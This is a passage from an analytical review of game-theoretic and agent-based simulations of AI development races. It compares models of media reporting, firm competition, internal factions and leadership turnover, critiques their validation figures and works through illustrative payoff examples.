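Sanctions can also come from customers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates creators, who make safe or unsafe AI products, and users, who decide whether to adopt them. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow either a paid media outlet, which usually identifies unsafe creators correctly, or a free one, which guesses.

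A creator earns 0.4 from each adoption and pays extra to be safe. If the good outlet is right 90% of the time and every user follows it, a safe creator earns 0.36 minus the cost of safety and an unsafe one earns 0.04, so being safe earns more as long as it costs less than 0.32. In the simulations, cooperation broke down at a lower cost, about 0.25. It also failed when good reporting was too expensive or too inaccurate.

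Full cooperation never lasts, because once all creators are safe, users who pay for reporting do worse than those who adopt everything, so they stop paying. Unsafe creators then exploit these users until reporting is worth paying for again.

The outcome also depends on starting conditions. In the version with infinitely many players and no mutation, 38.6% of the starting mixtures tested ended with unsafe products that nobody adopted. In the agent-based version, with 100 users, 50 creators and mutation rates of 1% and 2%, populations that began in this state regularly escaped it. Whether media can rescue a collapsed market therefore depends on how often people try something new, and neither version bases that rate on data.

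This game has no speed advantage and no final prize, so it cannot show whether media would remove the dilemma from a race. It is closer to the long race, where detection matters, than to the short race, where detection hardly matters. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also consider harm only to users who adopt the product, not to bystanders, who cannot protect themselves by reading a review and declining to buy.

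### Firms that divide their resources

In the models discussed so far, firms imitate each other. In equilibrium models, they instead calculate their best strategy, and they usually choose an amount of safety rather than simply Safe or Unsafe. Results that appear in both kinds of model are unlikely to come from imitation.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the conditional risk (the probability of disaster once somebody reaches AGI) rises. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise this risk, and firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

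Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner gains 100, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in one. The expected value of reaching AGI is then 50 − 100 = −50 for the winner. But a firm that stays out expects −100, while one that joins with a one-in-five chance of winning expects −90, if its entry adds no risk. In the basic game, by contrast, a high enough risk makes players careful because the risk-taker loses its own winnings.

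In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the effect of the prize from the effect of the shared risk. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists. A slower pace allows more time for safety research.

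Gan asks how much an extra month must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept the delay. With *N* laboratories, this hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each laboratory counts only its own part of the danger it creates. In the main example *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is one half, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

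| Three laboratories | Length of period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but the prize no longer depends on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If each laboratory instead counts all the danger from its own research but still competes for the prize, the probability is 33%. Both forces affect the result, as they did in the table of dilemma zones, and their combined effect is much larger than the effect of either alone.

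These percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. Fitting the model this way is bound to make the prize look important, because the prize has to account for whatever speed the other terms do not explain. The prize explains 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. Its share falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead. The fitting also fails when the period is shorter than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months.

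The direction of the effects is more informative. If the number of laboratories rises from two to three to four while the value of winning stays the same, the share spent on capability research rises from 11% to 50% to 95%, its upper limit. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. This calculation divides the danger among the laboratories, so adding one creates no new danger by itself. If each new laboratory brings its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one up to five.

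Requiring laboratories to devote more computing power to safety reduces the risk of catastrophe less than one might expect. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits, which does not limit speed. Gan models a strong version of this accord by raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. Racing laboratories respond by moving faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. The basic game cannot produce this response because its players have only one safe speed and one unsafe speed.

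The two equilibrium models differ on what happens when one firm slows down by itself. According to the University of Chicago, rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, and a public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. In Gan's model, a small step back by one laboratory can make the others slow down or speed up. It improves their odds of winning, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make extra speed more rewarding. They slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory keeps whoever wins. With two laboratories any prize is enough, but with five it must be more than 15 times that amount. In the main example, a drastic step does slow the rivals. If one laboratory alone adopts the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, which achieves 27% of the risk reduction the rule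 would bring if it bound everyone.

### Claims that recur and claims that do not

The most widely shared result, that more competitors mean more danger, appears in models with quite different mathematics. But all of them assume that the leader has a large advantage in winning the prize, so their agreement does not show whether the result holds without that assumption.

| Claim | Models that support it | Where it fails or what it needs |
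|---|---|---|
| More competitors make a race more dangerous | Armstrong and colleagues; the basic game with more players; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan | Fails in the basic game if players divide the prize by speed and setbacks hit only Unsafe players |
| Racers take more risk than is good for them jointly | The basic game in its short-race dilemma zone; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan | Needs a prize for speed or a shared risk; the long race can have the opposite problem |
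| A high enough risk makes racers careful without regulation | The basic game; Fudenberg and Koh | Fails for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues when many firms compete, because staying out gives no protection |
| One firm's restraint slows its rivals | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan, in part | Depends on the size of the prize and the number of rivals |
| Extra resources make firms safer | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Needs few competitors |
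| A few well-connected developers can make the rest safe | Cimpeanu and colleagues | Needs hubs to earn more because they have more links |
| Sanctions can suppress useful risk-taking | Han and colleagues | Needs a zone where Unsafe is jointly better |
| Good reporting can keep developers safe without a regulator | Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | Needs income that depends on users; untested in a race for a large prize |

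## Factions inside a developer or state

In every model behind the claims in that table, each developer has one set of preferences. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published simulation of an AI race in which explicit factions inside a developer or state must settle on a joint move. A limited search of preprints and the web found none, but it could easily have missed work that uses other terms.

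Some recent work comes close to simulating factions within a developer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) has language models play six invented companies whose descriptions follow the public positioning of real laboratories. It prompts each model as "the strategy team at an AI model company" to divide the company's effort among research, safety and product. Those three areas would be natural factions, but a single model decides for the whole team, so the simulation cannot represent disagreement within it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models race in groups of two to five, also treats each company as a single agent. A model of the AGI race from the research organisation RAND reduces each competitor to one strategic choice, whether to accelerate, and *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* is about competitive pressure between laboratories.

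*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games played by people, in which a country's government and its laboratories are separate players. The government tends to focus on competition with China, while the laboratories focus on rapid development. These players act independently, as sub-units do, and no rule combines their preferences into one national move.

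### Leaders and followers

Military and intelligence analysts have wanted simulated states with internal politics for much longer, because they need to know how different groups in a country will react to a threat or an offer of aid. *Modeling Factions for ‘Effects Based Operations’* (Silverman, Bharathy and colleagues, 2007) describes FactionSim, a program in which each faction has a leader, more than 1,000 followers, and two sub-factions, one loyal and one fringe, with their own leaders. Each faction also has three stores of resources, called tanks, which hold its wealth, armed strength and political support.

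In each turn, which stands for a week, the leader considers possible actions, such as attacking a rival, investing at home or sending aid to an ally. It estimates what each would do to the tanks, then adds considerations that textbook game theory leaves out. Silverman, Silverman and colleagues (2020), in *StateSim*, a later account of the same line of work, write the payoff from an action as

*R* + *Q* − *C* − |*K*| + *E*,

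where *R* is the resources nobody contests, *Q* the resources at stake, *C* the cost of the action, *K* the change it makes to relationships, and *E* its emotional value to the leader. The last two terms can make a leader do things that bring no material gain. In a simulation of Iraq, the Shia faction occasionally attacked insurgents who had nothing left to seize, simply because they were enemies.

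Followers can also fight for the leader, vote, grumble, protest, rebel or leave. Their decisions about membership set the level of the political tank, and a leader with a low tank has fewer people to recruit. The leader alone picks the faction's move, but a leader who strays too far from the followers' values loses the means to carry out later moves.

Grievance pushes followers from one option to the next. In a model of the 2004 insurgency in southern Thailand, 160 villagers simulated in detail spread their views through a larger population simulated in less detail. At the start, 85% of the Muslim population were neutral or merely disagreed with the government. After two simulated years of growing repression, that share had fallen to 7%, and 56% had turned to protest or violence.

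StateSim has a different rule for councils of tribal elders. Each elder decides as a leader would, and the program averages their decisions, giving more weight to elders of higher status.

This much detail requires about 600 behavioural parameters for each agent in FactionSim. A leader with nine possible actions towards each of three rivals has 729 combinations of actions every turn, and the three rivals together have about 387 million. Silverman and colleagues reply that the parameters are no longer free, because they take most of them from established methods of personality profiling and fix them with data before any experiment begins. This reply is fair if the finished models pass tests on new data.

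### What the validation figures cover

For the Thai model, Silverman and colleagues used events from January to June 2004 to set the parameters and events from July to December to test them. They had no surveys of grievance, so they compared simulated grievance with the severity of real incidents, counting each death as 100 injuries. The two were related at an average confidence level of 88% over 30 runs, below the 95% that researchers usually require.

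The test of the leader is more troubling. The real prime minister took 52 decisions in the test period and the simulated one took 56, and the modellers sorted both sets into negative, neutral and positive actions. They then calculated a statistic, *M*, using the standard formula for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one set of decisions reveals about the other. The two sets have entropies (a measure of unpredictability) of 0.681 and 0.760 and a joint entropy of 1.396, so *M* is 0.681 + 0.760 − 1.396 = 0.045. The modellers took this low value as a sign of a close match, but *M* would have been 0.681 if the real decisions had fully determined the simulated ones. As it is, the real decisions remove less than 7% of the uncertainty about the simulated ones. The simulated leader may have been harsh about as often as the real one, but the figure is almost no evidence that he was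 harsh at the same times. The 2020 account repeats the figure as evidence that the real and simulated actions were identical.

The Thai government in this model had no factions, oddly enough. The modellers gave the prime minister a security force and left out the rest of his own side. In 2006 a military junta removed him, and Silverman and colleagues comment that rivals in his own camp had noticed his falling support before he did. They had not set up that game. (StateSim still does not simulate governments changing hands.)

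StateSim has had one larger test, as part of a comparison of ways to forecast instability run by DARPA, the American military research agency. The StateSim team built models of Thailand, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Vietnam with data from 2002 and 2003. A DARPA contractor, not the team, then ran the models to predict five kinds of event, such as coups, rebellions and repression, in each quarter from 2004 to 2006. This produced 240 predictions, each an average of 12 runs, about quarters that had already passed. Silverman and colleagues report an accuracy of 88%, a precision of 68% (the share of predicted events that happened) and a recall of 84% (the share of actual events that the models predicted).

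Together, the three percentages imply that about 52 of the 240 cases were events, so a forecaster who always predicted no event would have been right 78% of the time. StateSim did better, but about 20 of its roughly 64 alarms were false. The models' builders report the results themselves, though they acknowledge that the statistical models in the same programme did better. Those models used a handful of variables and covered about 200 countries, while StateSim covered four.

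Silverman and colleagues recommend using statistical models to predict where a crisis will occur and StateSim to explore possible responses, since statistical models can't test interventions. But advice about interventions is reliable only if the simulated mechanism is right, and a good forecast doesn't establish that. Silverman and colleagues report no run with the factions switched off, so these figures don't show whether including leaders, followers and grievances improved the predictions over those of a model with four unitary governments.

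Most of the other evidence comes from acceptability tests, in which users judge whether the agents behave realistically. Analysts at the British Ministry of Defence accepted several models in 2019 and 2020. The first author built a model of Belarus in two hours and judged that it matched events closely, except that the simulated government, unlike the real one, did not arrest and torture demonstrators. He suggests that a few minutes of work on the government's leader could make the model robust, but if a modeller can correct a model that quickly once the facts are known, its agreement with those facts is weak evidence.

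### Branches of government as agents

AGILE, a simulation the US government funded in the early 2000s for intelligence analysts, divides a state into agents that usually stand for branches of government instead of individuals. In a model of the 1995–96 crisis between China and Taiwan, each side has a leader and four advisers for economic, military, diplomatic and social affairs.

The procedure within each government goes as follows:

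1. Each adviser nominates its most important unmet goal as an issue.
2. The leader ranks the issues by the influence of the advisers who raised them.
3. For each issue in turn, every agent may propose an action, and the leader picks the most promising one, again partly by the influence of whoever proposed it.
4. All the agents vote on that action in the light of their own goals, and the government carries it out if it passes.

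Influence matters here both in setting the agenda and in choosing the action, but an adviser with little influence can still help vote an action down.

The developers ran the crisis 100 times, for 65 simulated weeks each, with varied starting conditions. A handful of runs closely matched the historical record, but some resemblance is to be expected from so many varied runs. The developers acknowledge that they had made no thorough quantitative evaluation. Intelligence analysts had looked at the models and thought they made sense.

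A second exercise, set in an imagined 2005, bears more directly on factions. When the analysts gave Taiwan's economic adviser more influence, China used less military force. The set-up ensures that Taiwan behaves more cautiously when it listens more to this adviser, though China's reaction had to come out of the simulation. But a unitary Taiwan that cared more about its economy might well have had the same effect on China, and the developers report no run that tests this.

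### Two factions and one choice

These programs contain at least three aggregation rules: a leader who decides under pressure from followers, a council with weighted members, and a leader's choice that goes to a vote. A small example shows how much the outcome can depend on the rule. Its beliefs are invented, and it does not come from a published model.

In the basic race game, at the usual speed of 1.5, a developer with no idea what its rival will do should play Safe if it puts the setback risk above about 0.778. Inside the developer, two factions have equal influence. The speed faction puts the risk at 0.6, and the safety faction puts it at 0.9.

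| Aggregation rule | Developer's move | Single belief with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two probabilities | Unsafe | 0.75 |
| Average of the two odds (geometric) | Safe | 0.79 |
| Safety faction can veto Unsafe | Safe | 0.9 |
| Speed faction can veto Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 |
| Leader drawn at random from the two factions | Safe half the time | None |

The rule alone determines the move, as it did for the two ministries that disagreed about ASI, and even the kind of average matters. A risk of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, and a risk of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of 1.5 × 9, or 3.67 to 1. That is a probability of 0.786, just above the threshold. Statisticians use both kinds of average to combine expert opinions, and a modeller could pick either without much thought.

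The ordinary average leads to Unsafe because the speed faction expects to gain more from it than the safety faction expects to lose. With the short race's payoffs, and ignoring the small round payoffs, the speed faction expects Unsafe to earn about 20 more per round than Safe, while the safety faction expects it to earn about 14 less. Unlike a veto, the average depends on the size of these differences.

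The rule also affects which policies work. If a regulator cut the speed advantage from 1.5 to 1.2, the threshold would fall to 0.72 and a developer that averages probabilities would switch to Safe. A developer under either veto would not change its choice. Under the speed faction's veto, no cut could bring about a switch to Safe, because the threshold never falls below 0.67 as long as Unsafe is faster.

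### When a single decision-maker would do

The last column of the table shows that the divided developer acts like a unitary developer with a single belief about the risk. When it averages its factions' beliefs, it makes the same move as a unitary developer that believes the risk is 0.75, at every speed advantage and not just at 1.5. With a safety veto it acts like a unitary developer with the higher belief, and with a speed veto like one with the lower belief. The modeller could have replaced the factions with that single belief from the start, so adding them reveals little about races.

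The point holds for any number of factions and any fixed rule that involves no chance. Given the players' positions and past moves, such a rule always gives either Safe or Unsafe. A unitary actor whose perceived risk is 0.9 in each situation where the rule gives Safe, and 0.6 in each situation where it gives Unsafe, makes the same move every time. Rivals who see only the moves then respond in the same way, and the race unfolds identically.

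If a random rule selects the faction in charge, a unitary actor with one fixed belief cannot reproduce the resulting behaviour, because it does not alternate between moves. The modeller can fix this by using a coin toss to set the unitary actor's belief to 0.6 or 0.9. Rivals may not know which faction is in charge, but this does not distinguish a divided actor from a unitary one, since they would be just as uncertain about a single leader whose beliefs they did not know.

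One can object that this proves too much, because a unitary actor whose belief can change freely can copy any behaviour, including that of factions whose influence rises and falls. The better comparison is with a reasonable unitary actor, whose belief changes only when it learns something about the risk. This actor still copies factions with fixed beliefs and fixed influence, and it stays close to them when new evidence arrives. Suppose both factions see a warning sign that is twice as likely when a setback is coming. Their beliefs rise to 0.75 and 0.947, an average of 0.849, while a unitary actor that starts at 0.75 moves to 0.857. The difference could matter only very near a threshold, and it disappears if the developer averages the factions' odds instead of their probabilities.

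Factions with a fixed rule may still be useful for description. It is easier to find out whether a company's safety team can block a launch than to find out what the company believes, and analysts who used AGILE could read who had proposed what. But the race will run as it would with unitary actors. Division can change the results only if the choices are inconsistent in a way that no single set of preferences allows, or if the factions' influence changes with events.

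Inconsistency requires at least three options. Suppose a developer can race safely, race unsafely or quit, and three equally sized factions decide by majority vote. The safety team prefers racing safely, then quitting, then racing unsafely. The product team prefers racing unsafely, then racing safely, then quitting. The investors prefer quitting and selling the company, then racing unsafely, then racing safely, which is slower and costs the most.

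Two of the three factions then prefer racing unsafely to racing safely, two prefer quitting to racing unsafely, and two prefer racing safely to quitting. These majority preferences form what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. No unitary actor with a stable ranking behaves like this. The final choice depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three results. For example, if the first vote is between racing safely and racing unsafely, racing unsafely wins and then loses to quitting.

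Such a cycle cannot occur when factions choose only between Safe and Unsafe, but it could if they voted on whole strategies, since even the basic game has three.

### Influence that changes during the race

When influence responds to events, two moves are enough to show how a divided developer can differ from a unitary one. If the safety faction in the example starts with 65% of the influence, the average belief is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.795, and the developer plays Safe. The developer then falls behind, the speed faction claims it was right, and the safety faction's share drops to 55%. The average falls to 0.765, and the developer plays Unsafe. Nobody has learned anything new about the risk, so a reasonable unitary actor that started at 0.795 would have kept playing Safe.

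Whether a safety faction regains its influence after its developer catches up can change a whole race. If two developers with such factions start level and both play Safe, they play Safe to the end unless something disturbs them. A computer failure might delay one of them by half a step. If its safety faction regains influence as soon as the developers are level, the delayed developer plays Unsafe for one round, catches up, and both return to Safe. If the faction never regains influence, the delayed developer keeps playing Unsafe after catching up and overtakes the other. The other developer's safety faction then loses influence too, and both play Unsafe for the rest of the race. The same delay could not turn a safe race into an unsafe one between two unitary developers with a fixed belief of 0.795.

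The result is fragile, though. The developer switches to Unsafe only if the safety faction's share drops below about 59%, so a fall from 65% to 60% would not change its choice. A fall to 55% would also make no difference if the safety faction put the risk at 0.95 instead of 0.9, because the average would still be 0.79. Reporting only the first set of numbers would hide this, because those values fall on either side of the threshold.

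The version where influence recovers at once also produces an artefact. If the initial delay is 0.3 steps instead of 0.5, the delayed developer overshoots and is 0.2 steps ahead after one Unsafe round. Its rival, now behind, plays Unsafe and moves 0.3 ahead, and the two keep overtaking each other until the race ends, each playing Unsafe every other round. The shorter delay therefore does far more damage than the longer one, which is absurd. This happens because influence drops at the slightest gap. If the factions ignored gaps of up to a quarter of a step, the cycle would stop.

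A more serious doubt is whether the example needs factions. A modeller could get the same race from a unitary strategy that plays Safe when level or ahead and Unsafe when behind. Real people may behave like that without any internal politics. Fernández Domingos and Han trace some of the unsafe play in their experiment to fear of falling behind, and each of their participants decided alone. So if a simulated developer becomes careless when it is losing, this doesn't show that a struggle between factions caused it.

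Followers in Silverman's models can leave, which suggests an effect that is harder to get from a single decision-maker. To continue the illustration, suppose a developer has 100 staff, 65 of them in the safety faction, and each faction's influence equals its share of the staff. The developer plays Safe. If 15 members of the safety faction resign over pay or a quarrel with management, the faction has 50 of the remaining 85 staff. Its influence falls to 59% and the average belief is 0.776. The developer then switches to Unsafe, even though its position in the race and everyone's opinion of the risk are unchanged.

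The departures can also make a rival more cautious. If all 15 join a developer that also started with 100 staff, 58 of them in the safety faction, that developer's average belief rises from 0.774 to 0.790 and it switches from Unsafe to Safe, so the two developers have swapped choices. A unitary model treats each developer's belief as separate, so it does not link one developer's loss of caution to the other's gain.

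StateSim's political tank would have the opposite effect. Followers who leave reduce the leader's support, and a leader who foresees this may give in to keep them. The threat of resignation then works much like a veto, and the developer plays Safe with all 100 of its staff still in place. But most of StateSim's leaders look only one step ahead, so they would give in only if the loss showed up in the next turn. If people resign one at a time, the loss in any single turn may never be large enough to make these leaders give in.

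## Changes of leadership during a race

Leaders in StateSim stay in office even if they lose followers. Real boards and electorates replace their leaders, and a successor can reverse a safety policy in a day, without any gradual shift in factions' influence. A limited search of recent preprints found no AI-race model that includes changes of leadership, but political scientists have simulated such changes in models of war and dictatorship.

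### What a turnover rule has to specify

Someone must have the power to remove the leader. *Selectorate theory* explains how leaders stay in power by distinguishing the selectorate, everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay. One of the theory's developers explains in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* that it also covers companies, where shareholders vote. A chief executive who needs a few votes on a small board is in a very different position from a president who needs millions.

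The modeller also has to decide what triggers removal, because this affects what leaders do to keep their jobs. Suppose a leader cares only about staying in office and faces a careful rival. Safe always leads to a tie, while Unsafe has a 40% chance of an outright win and otherwise ends in a setback. If the board dismisses leaders only after a setback, Safe is the better choice. But if it dismisses anyone who fails to win outright, choosing Safe guarantees dismissal, so the same leader chooses Unsafe.

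A trigger for removing a leader does not restrain one who must leave anyway. In *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi use a formal model to show that fear of losing office can restrain democratic leaders from going to war, but only if they can be re-elected. The model therefore predicts that democracies with term limits are more prone to conflict, especially in a leader's last permitted term.

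Dismissals can shift a developer towards Unsafe even if the board has no preference between Safe and Unsafe successors. Suppose half the candidates favour Safe and half favour Unsafe, and the board picks one at random. Safe leaders fall behind more often, so they face a 20% chance of dismissal after each round, compared with 5% for Unsafe leaders. In the long run, Unsafe leaders are in charge 80% of the time, although nobody has changed their mind. If a nine-round race starts with a Safe leader, there is about a 53% chance that an Unsafe leader is in charge in the last round. Dismissal makes Unsafe more common within this developer, as imitation does in a population of developers.

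Succession rules can matter even before a leader leaves. In *Succession Rules and Leadership Rents*, Konrad and Skaperdas compare two rules that give the old leader's supporters different roles under a new leader. Under the rule they call divide-et-impera, losing a succession struggle is so bad for supporters that they have to fight harder to avoid it, which lets the sitting leader pay them less. By the same logic, a safety team might put up with more from its current chief executive if a new one could dismiss the team.

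The modeller has to decide whether rivals can foresee a change of leadership. If they know that a careful leader will soon leave, they may start racing before the successor arrives.

### Leaders who answer to supporters

*Democracy, war effort, and the systemic democratic peace* (Bausch, 2015) includes some of these parts in an agent-based model of democracies and autocracies. Two leaders bargain over a dispute and may go to war. Each leader then distributes the winnings to supporters at home and stands for reselection. Democratic leaders are more accountable than autocrats in the model because they answer to more people.

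The results below come from Peace Science Digest's *Democracies, Domestic Politics, and War*, a summary of the work.

| Leaders in the dispute | Disputes that end in war | How often leaders choose diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Two democrats | 2.5% | 99% |
| A democrat and an autocrat | Nearly a third | Democrat 98%, autocrat 74% |
| Two autocrats | 70% | About half the time |

These figures roughly fit a rule under which either leader can start a war. In a mixed pair, both leaders would then choose diplomacy in 73% of disputes (0.98 × 0.74), and the other 27% or so would lead to war. If that is the rule, autocrats start nearly all the wars between the two types.

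Democratic leaders who go to war spend nearly twice as much on it as autocrats, and they win almost two-thirds of the wars between the two types. They also spend more than they would in the Nash equilibrium. Both types start with the same resources, so the difference must come from their domestic rules. This makes the simulation more informative about internal politics than StateSim's forecasts, which included no such comparison.

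Peace between democracies is close to an assumption of the model, since Bausch gives democratic leaders more to fear from a bad result. The effect of democracy spreading is harder to foresee. According to Peace Science Digest, the number of wars starts to fall only once about 60% of governments are democratic. If the rates in the table stayed fixed and disputes arose between random pairs, the share of disputes ending in war would fall from 70% with no democracies to about 35% when half of governments are democratic. Something else in the model must cancel this fall, perhaps because leaders change their behaviour as the mix of governments changes. A result like this justifies a simulation, but a modeller would have to find its cause before applying it to AI developers.

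Researchers dispute the link between accountability and caution. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that selectorate theory clearly predicts peace between democracies only with "a few peculiar modeling choices" that its core assumptions do not justify. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, explain the same peace from nearly the opposite starting point. In their model, leaders make more concessions when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office is less painful. They hold that democratic leaders' tenure depends relatively little on the outcome.

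Both accounts are consistent with democracies rarely fighting each other, so that pattern does not settle which mechanism is right. Yet they have conflicting implications for a race. If Bausch's mechanism carries over, a board that punishes failure will make its chief executive more careful about entering a dangerous contest. If Debs and Goemans's does, the same board will make the chief executive less willing to compromise with a rival.

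*Democracy and War Effort* (Bausch, 2017) later tested leaders' behaviour in a laboratory experiment in which groups of people chose their leaders by democratic or autocratic rules. As expected, democratic groups punished leaders more often for losing wars. But democratic leaders were more likely than autocratic ones to choose conflict over a negotiated settlement, and they did not mobilise more resources for it. They were also less willing to settle once a war was under way, and they put more effort into its last round. This suggests that people modelling AI races need separate evidence on when leaders are dismissed and on how leaders respond to the threat of dismissal.

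### Bargains over the succession

*Simulating closed regimes with agent based models* (Bhavnani, Backer and Riolo, 2008) models decision-making in regimes such as Iraq, North Korea and Syria. In such regimes, the leader and a small elite may settle the succession among themselves, and outsiders learn little about the bargaining.

The model combines fixed rules of behaviour with a *landscape*. In models of this kind, each point on the landscape stands for a possible set of choices, and its height shows how good those choices are for the person making them. A leader's utility has several components, so a choice that improves one may worsen another. Leaders also have risk profiles, which let them depart from the choice that would maximise their utility. For example, a cautious leader might choose a certain but poor bargain over a better one that might fail.

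Bhavnani and colleagues ran two simple experiments on succession. Both leaders and elites agreed to surprising compromises, but these bargains were unstable.

A likely reason for such instability is that a change of leader also changes who has power. Suppose the founder of an AI developer wants Safe and its investors want Unsafe. They agree on a successor who promises to play Safe until the last third of the race. The founder steps down in return for this promise, but then cannot enforce it. The investors can press for Unsafe at once, and a successor who depends on them will probably give in. A model that draws the successor's preferences at random would leave out both the bargain and its collapse.

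Bhavnani and colleagues call their model exploratory, and its result is best treated as a possibility, not a measurement. The CoMSES catalogue of agent-based models lists no code for the model, which makes it harder for others to check how much the instability depends on the landscape or the risk profiles. The catalogue does give an address for the code of Bausch's model.

### What OpenAI's board crisis would require

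On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four of its six directors made the decision, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had no seat on the board. One of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, signed it too. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI named two interim chief executives and then agreed to bring Altman back under a largely new board.

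A rule that dismisses leaders when they fall behind would not have predicted this dismissal, because most observers thought OpenAI was ahead. It is also unclear whether the two sides were a safety faction and a speed faction. A review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Modelling the episode as a contest between Safe and Unsafe therefore means adopting a disputed account of what happened.

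The model could give leaders a small random chance of dismissal in each round to represent private disagreements that an outsider cannot observe. It would also need a second stage in which people without a formal vote can reverse the decision. Four directors removed Altman, but they could not keep him out once most of the staff threatened to leave. Because the employees made their threat together, the directors faced losing them all at once. StateSim's leaders, by contrast, might ignore a series of single resignations.

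### A race with a change of leader

The example below is an illustration, not a published model. Its speeds, prize and setback risk come from the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Its payoffs include only the prize, which the players split if they tie.

The race lasts nine rounds at the usual speeds of 1 step per round for Safe and 1.5 for Unsafe. The prize is 100, and a developer that plays Unsafe in every round has a setback risk of 0.6. If a careful leader plays Safe for four rounds and a new leader then plays Unsafe for five, the developer finishes at 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 steps and beats a rival that always plays Safe and finishes at 9.

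The value of this win depends on how risk builds up. If risk grows linearly with the number of Unsafe rounds, the setback risk is 0.6 × 5/9, or 0.33, and the expected prize is 66.7. If each Unsafe round instead carries a separate 9.7% chance of a setback, so that nine rounds again give a risk of 0.6, five Unsafe rounds carry a risk of about 0.40 and the expected prize is about 60. If a single Unsafe round brings the full risk of 0.6, the expected prize is 40, the same as for playing Unsafe throughout.

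| Developer's moves | Final position | Expected prize, linear risk | Expected prize, compounding risk | Expected prize, full risk after any Unsafe play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for nine rounds | 9 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe for eight, Unsafe for one | 9.5 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 40 |
| Safe for four, Unsafe for five | 11.5 | 66.7 | 60.1 | 40 |
| Unsafe for nine rounds | 13.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Under the linear and compounding rules, the developer does better by changing leaders than it would under either leader alone. The gain comes from the same loophole as in the basic game, where a few Unsafe rounds can win the whole prize at little risk. The loophole also implies that the best time to replace the careful leader is just before the last round, so the result is not a sound basis for advising boards.

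The advantage disappears if the developers divide the prize in proportion to the distance they cover. With linear risk, the developer that changes leaders then expects 37.4, compared with 50 under the careful leader and 24 under the other leader. A single leader who planned four Safe rounds and five Unsafe ones would get the same results as two leaders.

The analysis so far assumes that the rival doesn't react. If it copies the developer's previous move, it switches to Unsafe one round late and finishes at 11 steps, half a step behind, so the developer still wins. But if the rival knows the date of the change, it can switch at the same time. With linear risk, the two then tie at 11.5 steps and expect 33.3 each, whereas a surprise change is worth 66.7 to the developer. If the rival switches a round earlier, it finishes at 12 steps and expects 60, while the developer gets nothing.

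Rivals may also know that a change is possible without knowing when it will come. Suppose any Unsafe play brings the full risk, and the careful leader has a 10% chance after each round of losing office to someone who plays Unsafe from then on. The careful leader then has a 43% chance (0.9 to the power of 8) of still being in office in the ninth round. A rival that always plays Safe gets half the prize only if that happens, so it expects about 21.5. If it always plays Unsafe, it stays ahead whatever happens and expects 40. The rival therefore plays Unsafe from the start, even if it is certain that the current leader is sincere. If the leader were sure to stay, the rival would expect 50 from Safe and would choose that instead.

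Safe is the rival's better choice only if the chance of such a change after each round is below about 2.75%. A developer could achieve this by making its leader harder to remove, or by binding successors to the same safety policy. Binding successors would work without making a bad leader harder to remove. A unitary actor that might randomly change its mind would produce the same race, but a modeller who assumed stable preferences would have no reason to include that possibility and would overlook both remedies.

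This effect of turnover also depends on the risk rule. With linear risk, the rival has a reason to play Unsafe even if the careful leader is certain to stay, because playing Unsafe for one round in an otherwise Safe race raises the rival's expected prize from 50 to 93.3.

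## Rival units inside a larger actor

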